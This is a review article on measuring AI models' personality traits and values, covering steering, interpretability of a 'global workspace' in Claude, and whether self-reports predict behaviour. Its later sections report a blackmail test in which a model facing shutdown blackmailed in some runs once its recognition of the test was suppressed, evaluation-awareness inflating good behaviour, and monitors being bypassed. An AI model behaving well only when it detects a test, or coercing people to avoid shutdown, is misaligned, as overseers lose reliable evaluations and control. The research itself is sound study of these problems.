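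The researchers also tried setting a minimum value for the projection. In the example with two numbers, a minimum of 3 would raise the reply at 2.0 to 3.0 and leave a reply at 4.0 unchanged. Setting a minimum reduced harmful answers to manipulative role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent in two models, without lowering their overall performance on four ability tests. The researchers chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the true reduction is probably a little smaller.

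In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant persona when the subject was coding and drifted away from it when a user was distressed or wanted to discuss the model's self-awareness. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position along the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on that message and much less on where the model was before. This makes a single reading a poor measure of a trait, which should persist across situations. Researchers also can't directly compare readings from two models, because each model has its own activations and its own axis.

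### From one feature to many situations

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (July 2026) address the problem of situations more directly, using Funder's idea that researchers should study persons, situations and behaviour together. They treat something inside the model as the "person" and check whether it has similar effects in many situations.

The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of the Big Five traits, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one typical of someone high in the trait and the other of someone low in it. Because both reactions share a situation, a feature that responds only to the situation should be active equally often for both. The feature chosen for conscientiousness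 was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. After the researchers reworded everything, the figures were 349 and 20, so the feature wasn't just responding to particular words.

Zhang and colleagues then turned each feature up or down while the model advised people in everyday situations. The table shows how often the model chose the advice typical of someone high in the trait.

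| Trait | Feature turned down | Unchanged | Feature turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

All five features moved the advice in the expected direction, though the openness feature had almost no effect, and at least 94 per cent of the answers remained usable. The standard for choosing features was also low, since a feature needed to produce a clear and coherent change on only one test question.

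A comparison method that used the difference between averages, as in the two-number example, had mixed results. It moved agreeableness and openness further than the single features did, and 94 to 99 per cent of those answers were usable. But pushing in either direction lowered the scores for conscientiousness and extraversion, and when the researchers used the method to change neuroticism, only 14 to 28 per cent of the answers were usable. They report only one strength for this method and used it in the layers they had picked for the single features, so a weaker push in other layers might have worked better for these three traits. Even so, a neuroticism score of 93 per cent means little when six out of seven answers are unusable, so researchers need to check that the steered model is still making sense.

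The researchers then steered the model during a test of social skills. Turning up neuroticism made it worse at following rules and better at creative tasks, and turning up extraversion improved expression but reduced attention to detail. Zhang and colleagues consider these patterns consistent with research on people. The match is suggestive, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had made their predictions in advance, because research on human personality is so extensive that one can find a precedent for many different patterns.

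The interventions show that these features can change what the model advises, but not that the unsteered model's 21.2 per cent on neuroticism comes from the neuroticism feature. Because the study tested only one model, it can't show whether the feature explains differences between models, as a trait explains differences between people.

### Knowing how traits go together

In September 2026, Geng and colleagues compared how traits relate to one another in a model and in people's impressions. The human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. If characters rated as brave also tend to be rated as honest, those two scales correlate. The researchers computed this correlation for every pair of scales.

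The researchers had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct respond to scenarios as characters from the two ends of each scale, and took the difference in activations as that scale's direction. They then computed how similar each pair of directions was, which gave them a table for the model to compare with the one from people. Both tables covered the same 385 scales and 73,920 pairs, and the correlation between them was 0.77. It was still 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs of scales that people treat as nearly the same, so the model wasn't merely recognising synonyms. The match was poor for scales such as "Coke–Pepsi", on which most characters get middling ratings.

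Two dimensions accounted for 59 per cent of the variation among the model's directions. One corresponded roughly to intellectual competence and the other to social warmth. Psychologists had found both dimensions in people's impressions of one another in the 1960s. Nothing in the procedure specified how the scales should relate.

The match between Qwen's trait directions and the human table is good evidence that Qwen has learned how people think traits go together, but not about Qwen's own traits. To find a direction for cunning, the researchers told Qwen to be Petyr Baelish, a schemer from *Game of Thrones*, so the direction describes how Qwen portrays cunning people. A novelist who isn't cruel can still know that cruel characters tend to hold grudges. The human table also describes impressions, so the study compares two sets of beliefs about characters. Geng and colleagues point out that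 the match is structural and doesn't establish that the model uses this structure.

In a further test, the researchers put dialogue from 256 other fictional characters through the model and compared its projections with the human ratings. The typical correlation was 0.33 across all the scales. For a few characters it was negative, because the measure picks up how a character talks. Robin Hood's companion Little John speaks bluntly, so he scored as cold, while people rate him as warm. A monitor that used these directions could make the opposite mistake with a chatbot that speaks kindly while doing harm.

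To show that a direction measures a trait of the model, researchers would have to record activations when the model isn't playing a character, find that their position along the direction is similar across unrelated tasks, and show that changing this position changes the model's behavior. Lu and colleagues came closest, but they found that the position changed with the conversation.

### A workspace inside Claude

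The studies above look for particular traits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for a more basic resemblance in how the whole system is organised. The paper, from the AI company Anthropic, tests the company's Claude models against global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its processing in specialised circuits, without awareness. In this account, a small part of the information enters a shared workspace, from which many circuits can read it. People can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

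Gurnee and colleagues first looked for information that the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final activations, from which it picks its words:

*J* = average of (change in final activations / change in this layer's activations)

*J* is an average over a thousand texts, because in any single text an activation might make a word more likely for some incidental reason. Combining *J* with the model's output weights gives one direction per word, which represents a general readiness to output that word now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions at a time.

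The model also uses this information to reason. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the animal as a spider, which neither the question nor the answer names. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, and when the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

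The J-space seems to be where this reasoning happens, although it holds little of the information. The researchers found another representation of the unspoken word without using *J*, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but replacing it with that of another word changed 61 per cent of the answers. Replacing the rest changed 28 per cent, and only 6 per cent once the researchers stopped the new word from getting back into the J-space.

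While Claude read a Spanish passage, researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so routine processing didn't depend on the representation they had replaced.

### Which structures match

The paper claims to find three structural signatures of a workspace. It also tests for ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace that the theory predicts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the findings with the human brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They helped develop the neuronal version of the theory and wrote the commentary at Anthropic's invitation.

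| | Human workspace, according to the theory | What Gurnee and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Neurons with long connections, densest in areas such as the prefrontal cortex | A middle band of layers, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, but no separate set of units |
| Capacity | Very limited (working memory holds three or four items) | About 25 word directions at once, but only about six unrelated words from a list, and one or two in any single layer |
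| Broadcast | Many circuits receive the contents | The next layer amplifies these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones |
| Ignition | Sudden and all-or-none | Blends of two country names settled on one of them at about the start of the middle band |

The evidence for broadcast includes an intervention on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to later ones. A small group of these heads copies J-space content especially faithfully. When the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations, the model reported it 54 per cent of the time. Removing the top 1 per cent of these heads reduced that to 9 per cent, while removing random heads caused no such drop.

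The location is less certain, because the method may fail to read the early layers. The experiment with blended names helps, since one of its measurements didn't use *J*. In the early layers, a blend of 60 per cent one country and 40 per cent another produced activations in roughly that proportion. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, the activations were close to those for one country or the other. Gurnee and colleagues added this test after Dehaene and Naccache drafted a commentary asking for something like it. It's still unclear whether this change reflects the same competition for entry as in the brain.

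Other differences are larger. The brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, while a language model's layers run once, in order, for each word. A model can extend a line of thought by writing words and reading them back. It can also look up its earlier activations in the same conversation, which people can't do with their own brain activity. Dehaene and Naccache also stress that Claude has no body and no enduring memory of its own past.

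Anthropic was studying its own models, so independent checks matter. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) includes a replication by Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models. He replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### What a workspace does not imply

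None of this shows that Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. Dehaene and Naccache think that entering the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something, so for them such tests bear directly on machine consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness requires loops of activity or a living brain can accept every result in the paper and still deny that Claude is conscious.

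Claude's own descriptions of experience don't settle the matter either. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space directions in some of the middle layers, the models described their stream of consciousness in flat, mechanical terms. But they also described other people's experiences that way, such as those of someone waiting by the phone for news they dread. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, not just the model's own.

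A workspace doesn't imply a self with its own aims. The base model already had a workspace, which didn't favour any particular point of view, and post-training then added the assistant's point of view. People may easily assume that a machine with a workspace also has a self, because their own conscious thoughts nearly always come with a sense of self.

The J-space can still help researchers study dispositions. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs and wrote that the situation was a test in 71 per cent of them. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", Claude mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or 7 per cent. Its good behaviour had partly depended on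 recognising the test, though in most runs it still refused on principle. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could become so routine that it bypasses the J-space, as writing Spanish did, and monitoring the J-space might then not reveal it.

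## Whether trait scores predict behaviour

Researchers need a model's parameters to look inside it, but anyone who can use a chatbot can give it a questionnaire. If the answers predicted what the model would do, a hospital could compare ten models in an afternoon. Several recent studies have checked whether the answers predict behaviour.

### Self-reports and laboratory tasks

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 language models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and keeping to goals. The models then did four tasks adapted from experiments on people.

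| Task | What the model did | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties | How much risk it took |
| Word pairing | Matched names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | How strongly its pairings favoured one group |
| Factual questions | Answered and stated its confidence, then reviewed the answer and stated its confidence again | Whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it stayed the same |
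| Moral dilemmas | Answered, then saw the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion | Whether it switched to the user's side |

Each model completed the trait self-reports and the tasks 27 times, with different standard prompts and randomness settings. For each task, the researchers estimated how behaviour changed with each self-reported trait and compared the direction of the change with what studies of people suggest. About 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction suggested by the human studies, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

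Chance alone would make about 5 per cent of the associations significant, so the questionnaires probably weren't pure noise. But anyone who used human psychology to interpret the scores would have been wrong about half the time, which counts against the claim that they reflect the same traits as in people. A developer could still predict behaviour from a link that reliably ran opposite to the human one, but the links also varied between tasks and model families, so no simple rule would have worked. Only the largest Qwen model matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82 per cent.

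Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable, and checked whether they could tell from a model's scores that it had received this instruction. They could tell easily from the questionnaire, where a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the instruction by about 52 (*e* to the power of 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy in the moral dilemmas multiplied the odds by 1.03, which gave them almost no information. Different wordings of the instruction changed these figures somewhat, but the effect on sycophancy stayed weak and inconsistent. Telling models to show self-control had no reliable effect on how they played the card game.

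The dilemmas may be a poor test of agreeableness, because a kind person doesn't have to give up a moral view when someone disagrees. The Big Five also predict particular actions only weakly in people, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering. The questionnaire and the instruction may still have used the wrong vocabulary, describing ways people differ from one another and chatbots don't.

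### A questionnaire about what chatbots do

Juan Manuel Contreras tested that explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. His 300 questions concern habits that post-training affects, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers nobody asked for, or agreeing with whatever the user thinks. In 240 of them, the model rates a statement from 1 to 5, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible replies. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

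Factor analysis of the ratings gave five dimensions, which do not correspond to the Big Five. Contreras named them responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness (original, confident opinions) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help). The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97, and the same five dimensions appeared when he analysed the two halves of the data separately.

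To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 requests in the casual style of an ordinary user. Each gave the model a chance to show one of the five tendencies without requiring it. Someone who asks for restaurant recommendations, for instance, may get firm opinions or a neutral list. Each model answered every request five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. Human raters, 151 in all, scored 300 of these, and a typical model received 37 ratings. Three language models also each rated all the responses except those from their own developer's models.

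| Dimension | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and model judges | People's ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The ratings given by people and by model judges had a mean correlation of 0.51, which shows that the models behaved differently from one another in ways that readers could see. The models' self-descriptions hardly reflected those differences. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people and judges agreed about it most. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

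### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A low correlation can also come from poor measurement of the behaviour. Random error spreads the ratings out without making them rise and fall with the questionnaire scores, so it pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of ratings)

The questionnaire's reliability is close to 1, so the ratings matter most here. Contreras estimated their reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and comparing the results. For verbosity it was only 0.31. Even a questionnaire that measured verbosity perfectly could therefore be expected to reach a correlation of only √0.31, or about 0.56. To estimate what the correlation would be with perfect ratings, divide by that ceiling:

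0.40 / √0.31 ≈ 0.72

(The paper reports 0.71 because of rounding.) That would be a strong relationship. But the guardedness ratings had a reliability of 0.62, and the same correction only changes their correlation from −0.14 to −0.18. The correlations for four of the five dimensions stay near zero, so unreliable ratings can't explain the gap in general.

The correction also increases the uncertainty. The 95 per cent interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by 0.56 gives about −0.3 to 1.3, which includes everything from a weak negative relationship to a perfect positive one. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also didn't predict how many words a model wrote (*r* = 0.12). If it predicts anything, it is probably the impression that a reply contains unwanted extras.

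Another result suggests that the problem starts with the questions themselves. Contreras ranked the models once by how they rated statements and once by the replies they chose in the described situations. Both sets of questions covered the same habits, but the two rankings were unrelated (the average correlation was −0.07). A model may answer rating scales in one way and choose replies in another, and neither necessarily matches what it does with a user.

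Several of the study's 25 models come from the same developers, so they aren't fully independent, and 20 requests can't cover much of what people ask a chatbot. But the interval for the mean correlation with people's ratings runs from −0.07 to 0.18, so a moderate relationship across the five dimensions is unlikely.

### Why model judges can mislead

Paying people to rate thousands of responses is expensive, so many developers use language models instead. Scores on the responsiveness scale had a correlation of 0.53 with model judges' ratings but 0.18 with people's ratings. Someone who had checked the scale only against model judges might well have called it valid.

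This can happen even when the judges agree with people. Suppose that models differ in how helpful they are and, independently, in how polished their manner is. The questionnaire measures only manner, people rate only helpfulness, and the judges weigh both equally. The judges' scores would then correlate at 0.71 with people's ratings and with the questionnaire, but people's ratings and the questionnaire would not correlate at all. The first correlation would come from helpfulness and the second from manner, so the two together could be falsely reassuring.

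Judges and tested models could easily share such a manner, because their developers train them in similar ways. Using three judges instead of one doesn't help if all three have the same bias, and the bias may even cause their high agreement. Contreras also tried to remove the effects of length, formatting and exclamation marks. The correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings was 0.67 after the adjustment, no lower than before, so these obvious features of style don't explain it.

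The evidence for a shared bias is still weak. If all three measures reflected a single quality, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings would be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The actual correlation is 0.18, but with 25 models the difference could be due to chance. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. It is enough to justify paying for a check against human ratings.

### When self-reports do predict

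Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that earlier studies, including their own, had made the test too hard. The Big Five traits describe people across all situations, so they are a poor guide to any one action even in humans. Psychologists who want to predict a particular action often ask about that action. According to the theory of planned behaviour, people's actions depend largely on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have over it.

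Researchers can ask a model a Big Five question, such as whether it sees itself as someone who is cautious, or they can ask about its intentions in a specific task, with an item such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, compared with about 0.20 for broad traits.

Kocielnik's group gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire, then versions of the four tasks from the earlier study. The task came either in the same conversation, with the answers still visible to the model, or in a new one. The researchers did not tell the model to act consistently in either case. The table gives the average within-model correlation, across 54 runs per task, between the behaviour-specific answers and what the model did.

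| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Without the bias task, the average in the same conversation was 0.40, within the range for people. The Big Five did not predict behaviour in either arrangement. The researchers tried two Big Five traits for each of the honesty, sycophancy and risk tasks, and even the better of the two reached only 0.07. So self-reports can predict behaviour if the questions name the behaviour.

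The results for sycophancy show why it also matters whether the model's answers are still in its context during the task. The sycophancy questionnaire, like the others, came in two versions, one describing independent judgement and the other describing deferring when uncertain. A model that has just rated statements about deferring may take them as a suggestion to defer, in which case the questionnaire influences the behaviour it is supposed to predict. When the researchers moved the task from the same conversation to a new one, the models still described themselves in much the same way (the two sets of self-reports correlated at 0.59), but their sycophancy in the two arrangements was uncorrelated (−0.02).

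A self-report can predict behaviour across conversations only if the behaviour is stable across them. Implicit bias was almost perfectly stable (0.98) and honesty partly so (0.45). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that self-reports remain predictive across conversations when something outside the immediate prompt, such as training, fixes the behaviour. Stability isn't sufficient, though, because risk-taking was nearly as stable as honesty (0.41) and self-reports still predicted it only weakly.

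For implicit bias, the link is stable but negative. Models that stated a stronger intention to categorise people without bias went on to make more stereotyped pairings, with a correlation of −0.66. The researchers compare this with people who try hard to suppress a prejudice, whose stated and implicit attitudes sometimes diverge. But in people generally the two correlate weakly and positively, at 0.15 to 0.25, so the models' result isn't typical of humans. Someone who knew the link was negative could use it to forecast behaviour, but taking the models at their word would have led to wrong forecasts.

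Results also varied widely between models. Pooled across tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14, even though its self-reports had matched human patterns best in the earlier study. A good result under one arrangement is therefore little guarantee of one under another.

Assigning the models characters, using 30 descriptions, generally made their self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next. But it did not restore the link between self-report and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and for honesty the link weakened from 0.53 to 0.38. A chatbot given a cautious character may therefore consistently describe itself as cautious while taking the same risks as before.

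Correlations within a model show whether a model that reports more caution under some settings also acts more cautiously under those settings. Contreras instead compared different models, which is the comparison a hospital needs when it wants to know whether the product that reports more caution is the more cautious one. Kocielnik and colleagues state that differences between models in self-report correspond to differences in behaviour, which would make questionnaires useful for that choice. Contreras mostly found otherwise, with more than twice as many models but a broader questionnaire. The two results would be compatible if specific questions also predict behaviour better than broad ones when different models are compared, and a study with specific questions and many models could settle this.

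### Records of working agents

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 existing records of agents at work on jobs such as fixing software, searching the web and handling customer enquiries. They removed records that were incomplete or too short, and models that appeared in only one type of task. They then took at most 30 records for each combination of model, task type and harness, which left 27,803 records from 80 models.

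A language model labelled each step by what the agent was doing, such as planning, reasoning or carrying out a command. A word-counting program measured the agent's language, including its pronouns, polite words and negations. Together these gave 318 features, such as how often an agent planned straight after evaluating a result. The researchers adjusted each feature for the task and the harness, then applied three tests of whether it behaved like a trait.

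| What could make a feature look like a trait by accident | Test | Minimum to pass |
|---|---|---|
| A few unusual runs produce a model's average | Split each model's runs on one type of task into random halves and correlate the averages | 0.70, after correcting for the smaller halves |
| Models differ only on one type of task | Correlate models' averages on one type of task with their averages on another | 0.30 on average |
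| Models hardly differ | Calculate how much of the variation lies between models, not between runs of the same model | 10 per cent |

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the stability test. Of those, 118 also held across types of task, and 79 of the 118 distinguished between models well enough to pass the third test.

The last threshold is low, which limits what can be predicted from a measure that passes it. One measure that passed was the share of an agent's labelled actions that were planning. Of the variation in that share, 24 per cent was between models and 76 per cent was between runs of the same model. A model's usual amount of planning therefore predicts its average over many jobs reasonably well but its next job poorly, and human traits have the same limitation.

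Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six factors, two describing actions and four describing language.

| Factor | What a high-scoring agent does | High-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before it acts | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models |
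| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Energetic | Describes its own checking in phrases such as "let me check" | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 |

Some of these names describe broader traits than the features measure. For example, an agent that wrote "please" and "thanks" while deleting the wrong files would count as responsible.

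The factors had almost no relation to the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The correlation was 0.12 between planfulness and conscientiousness and 0.07 between energy and extraversion, although both pairs should match. Across all 30 pairs of factor and trait, the average absolute correlation was 0.11. The reported significance levels imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores, and with that many models, unrelated numbers would give an average of about 0.10. Three of the 30 correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, when one or two would be expected by chance, and none of the three was between a factor and a trait that ought to match.

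With 65 models, though, the study can't rule out a weak relationship for every pair. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation between planfulness and conscientiousness runs from about −0.13 to 0.35, which includes the 0.30 usual in people. Response bias in the questionnaires could also hide a real link.

Past behaviour predicted behaviour much better than self-report did. A model's share of planning on one type of task correlated with its share on another at 0.52 on average. The comparison slightly favours past behaviour, because the researchers had selected features for this kind of consistency. Still, an agent's records from other work seem to be a better guide to how much it will plan than its self-report.

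### What the agent records leave out

Every record in the study came from one of 21 published collections of benchmark runs. The agents' jobs were realistic, but they were set in order to score the agents. The records can show that a tendency carries over from one kind of benchmark to another, but not whether it carries over to ordinary use, because they don't include any.

The labels are also rough. A person labelled 56 steps from eight records, and their agreement with the language model was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model labelled 22 of these steps as containing planning and 18 as containing reasoning, compared with 11 and 8 for the person. The planful and deliberate factors depend mainly on these two labels. Random labelling errors tend to cancel out over nearly a million steps, but systematic errors don't. If the labelling model is more likely to apply the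 planning label to one developer's writing style, that developer's models will look more planful.

Hidden reasoning could have a similar effect. The researchers counted an agent's written reasoning as part of its behaviour, and companies differ in how much of it they release. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on planfulness, and some of their planning may be missing from the records. Missing reasoning can't fully explain the low scores, because GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, also scored low.

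To check whether the factors depended on any one type of task, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different type each time. The planful and deliberate factors were almost unchanged every time. The absolutist factor was the least stable, and no factor matched it when they left out dialogue tasks.

More planful models also succeeded more often at their tasks (*r* = 0.38), and the researchers infer that planning directly helps. But newer models are both more planful and generally more capable, so the correlation could arise even if stating plans made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to vary how much the same model plans and compare how often it succeeds.

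### When a model recognises the test

All four studies assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. People often behave better when they know they are being watched, and language models can show a similar effect. Contreras cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, which found that models' Big Five answers became more socially desirable as they saw more questions, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The models seemed to detect that they were taking a test, and the shift was larger in more capable models. Contreras asked each question in a new conversation, which prevents questions from building up, but a model could still recognise a test from a single request to rate a statement from 1 to 5.

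This could explain part of the gap between self-report and behaviour. Contreras's questionnaire looks like a survey, while his 20 requests look like messages from a user in a hurry. If a model answers surveys one way and users another, the gap reflects the difference between the two situations as much as any failure of self-knowledge. Contreras acknowledges this, and his experiment can't separate the two explanations.

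Recognition matters more when the behaviour is dangerous. A test combines runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't:

rate in the test = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *a* is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and *b* is how often it misbehaves in the others. If the model seldom suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate of misbehaviour there will be close to *b*, which can't be calculated from the test result alone.

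In 180 runs of Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail. That result would normally rule out a blackmail rate above about 1.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But in 71 per cent of the runs, the model wrote that the situation was a test. Excluding those leaves about 52 runs, which can only rule out a rate above about 6 per cent. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, which would leave even fewer informative runs.

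The researchers got a figure of 7 per cent after suppressing words such as "fake" inside the model, but that figure doesn't measure *b* either, because the intervention may have changed other things.

Running the same test more often doesn't solve this. If the model recognised nearly all the runs as tests, a million of them would give a very precise rate for the mixture but reveal little about *b*. The error can also go the other way, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may play the villain when the story seems to call for one, and behave better with real emails. Since the error can go in either direction, nobody can simply add a safety margin to a test result and treat it as a forecast.

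The same problem applies to harmless traits. An agent that plans carefully on all 12 types of benchmark task may do so because it has learned what benchmarks reward. Comparing one benchmark with another can't detect this, because the agent could recognise both as tests. Measurements inside the model can help show whether it classifies a task as a likely test, but only people with access to its parameters can make them.

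The most direct check is to compare test results with records of how the same version of the model behaved in ordinary use, but none of the four studies has such records. A hospital could collect some by having the model draft replies to real patient messages for a few weeks, while staff read every draft but send only replies they write themselves. Staff could then see whether a model that looked cautious in the test also wrote cautious drafts for their patients.

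## Predicting how AI systems treat human values and priorities

The hospital's staff could read a few weeks of a model's drafts to learn whether it writes cautiously. Learning whether it will respect what patients care about would be harder, partly because people use "the model's values" to mean at least four different things.

A model has learned that people value privacy if it can predict that most patients would object to a booking clerk reading their psychiatric notes. It endorses privacy if it rates privacy as important when asked. It chooses by privacy if it picks the private option over, say, a faster one when a question offers both. It acts on privacy even when doing so slows its work if, halfway through booking 200 appointments, it could finish sooner by opening the notes but leaves them closed and reports that some bookings are incomplete.

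A model can know what people value without endorsing those values, as a con artist does. It can also endorse them without ranking them as people do when they conflict, or rank them that way in its answers without acting accordingly. Surveys measure endorsement, and questions that force a choice measure ranking. Few published studies measure how models act, though this matters most to anyone who gives an agent access to records or money.

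### What an AI should put first

In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) compared what people and models want from AI. They asked 11 models open-ended questions about what it means for an AI system to work well and sorted the answers into six themes. They then wrote two questions for each theme and had 75 models and 376 US adults rate them from 0 to 10.

| Theme | Models | People |
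|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | 9.81 | 6.93 |
| Social good | 9.74 | 7.25 |
| Performance | 9.24 | 6.73 |
| Adaptive capacity (learning and adjusting) | 9.04 | 7.46 |
| Relational integration (trust and ease of use) | 8.83 | 6.88 |
| Agency (setting its own goals) | 1.79 | 3.55 |

The models gave much higher marks overall. To compare priorities alone, the researchers subtracted each profile's own average from its six ratings, then calculated:

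profile fidelity = *r* × 1 / (1 + *d*)

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's profile and the average human one, and *d* is the typical distance between them, in points. A perfect match has a fidelity of 1. For the averages in the table, *r* is 0.98 and *d* is 1.56, so the fidelity is 0.98 × 0.39, or 0.38.

Lau and colleagues conclude that most models reproduced the human order of priorities but exaggerated the differences. The exaggeration is clear, since the other five themes scored an average of 7.5 points above agency among models and 3.5 points above it among people. The evidence for a shared order is much weaker. Without agency, the correlation between people's and models' scores falls from 0.98 to about 0.04. People put adaptive capacity first and ethics third, while models put ethics first and adaptive capacity fourth. The only clear agreement between people and models is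 that an AI shouldn't choose its own goals, and Lau and colleagues attribute the low agency ratings partly to the questions, which described strong forms of agency such as an AI setting its own purpose.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, had the highest score (0.575), while GPT-5 scored 0.296. Models in the bottom quarter scored low mostly because they rated agency even further below everything else, which many developers would consider desirable. Fifty-six of the 75 models came closer to the average person than the median individual did. Individuals have quirks that disappear in an average, and models tend to give typical answers, so this result doesn't mean the models are more human than people.

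People also answered "as an AI user" and models "as an AI model", so some of the difference may come from people describing a tool while models described themselves.

### When the format changes the answer

Lau's group had 11 models rank the six themes 20 times each using the same prompt, and most gave nearly the same ranking every time. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) varied the prompt in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. Without changing what the questions meant, they reversed the order of the options in some versions and asked for the answer in words instead of as a number in others.

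The researchers converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of a step on a four-point question. Changing the format often shifted the models' answers by more than that. A study that finds a model's opinions closer to those of Germans than of Nigerians might therefore have found the opposite if the options had been in reverse order.

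Khan and colleagues found the same instability in a task that doesn't mention values. They had GPT-4o rewrite real cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models then compared the versions as recruiters. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues also poorly predicted its agreement on others. When prompted to take a particular country's perspective, the models gave erratic answers unlike those of people there.

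These results mean that a survey score reflects both the model and the particular way the questions were asked. They don't prove that the models lack stable priorities.

### From choices to a utility scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria, and made them pick one rather than rate each on a scale. From many such choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it.

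The method assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little from one occasion to the next, in a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²))

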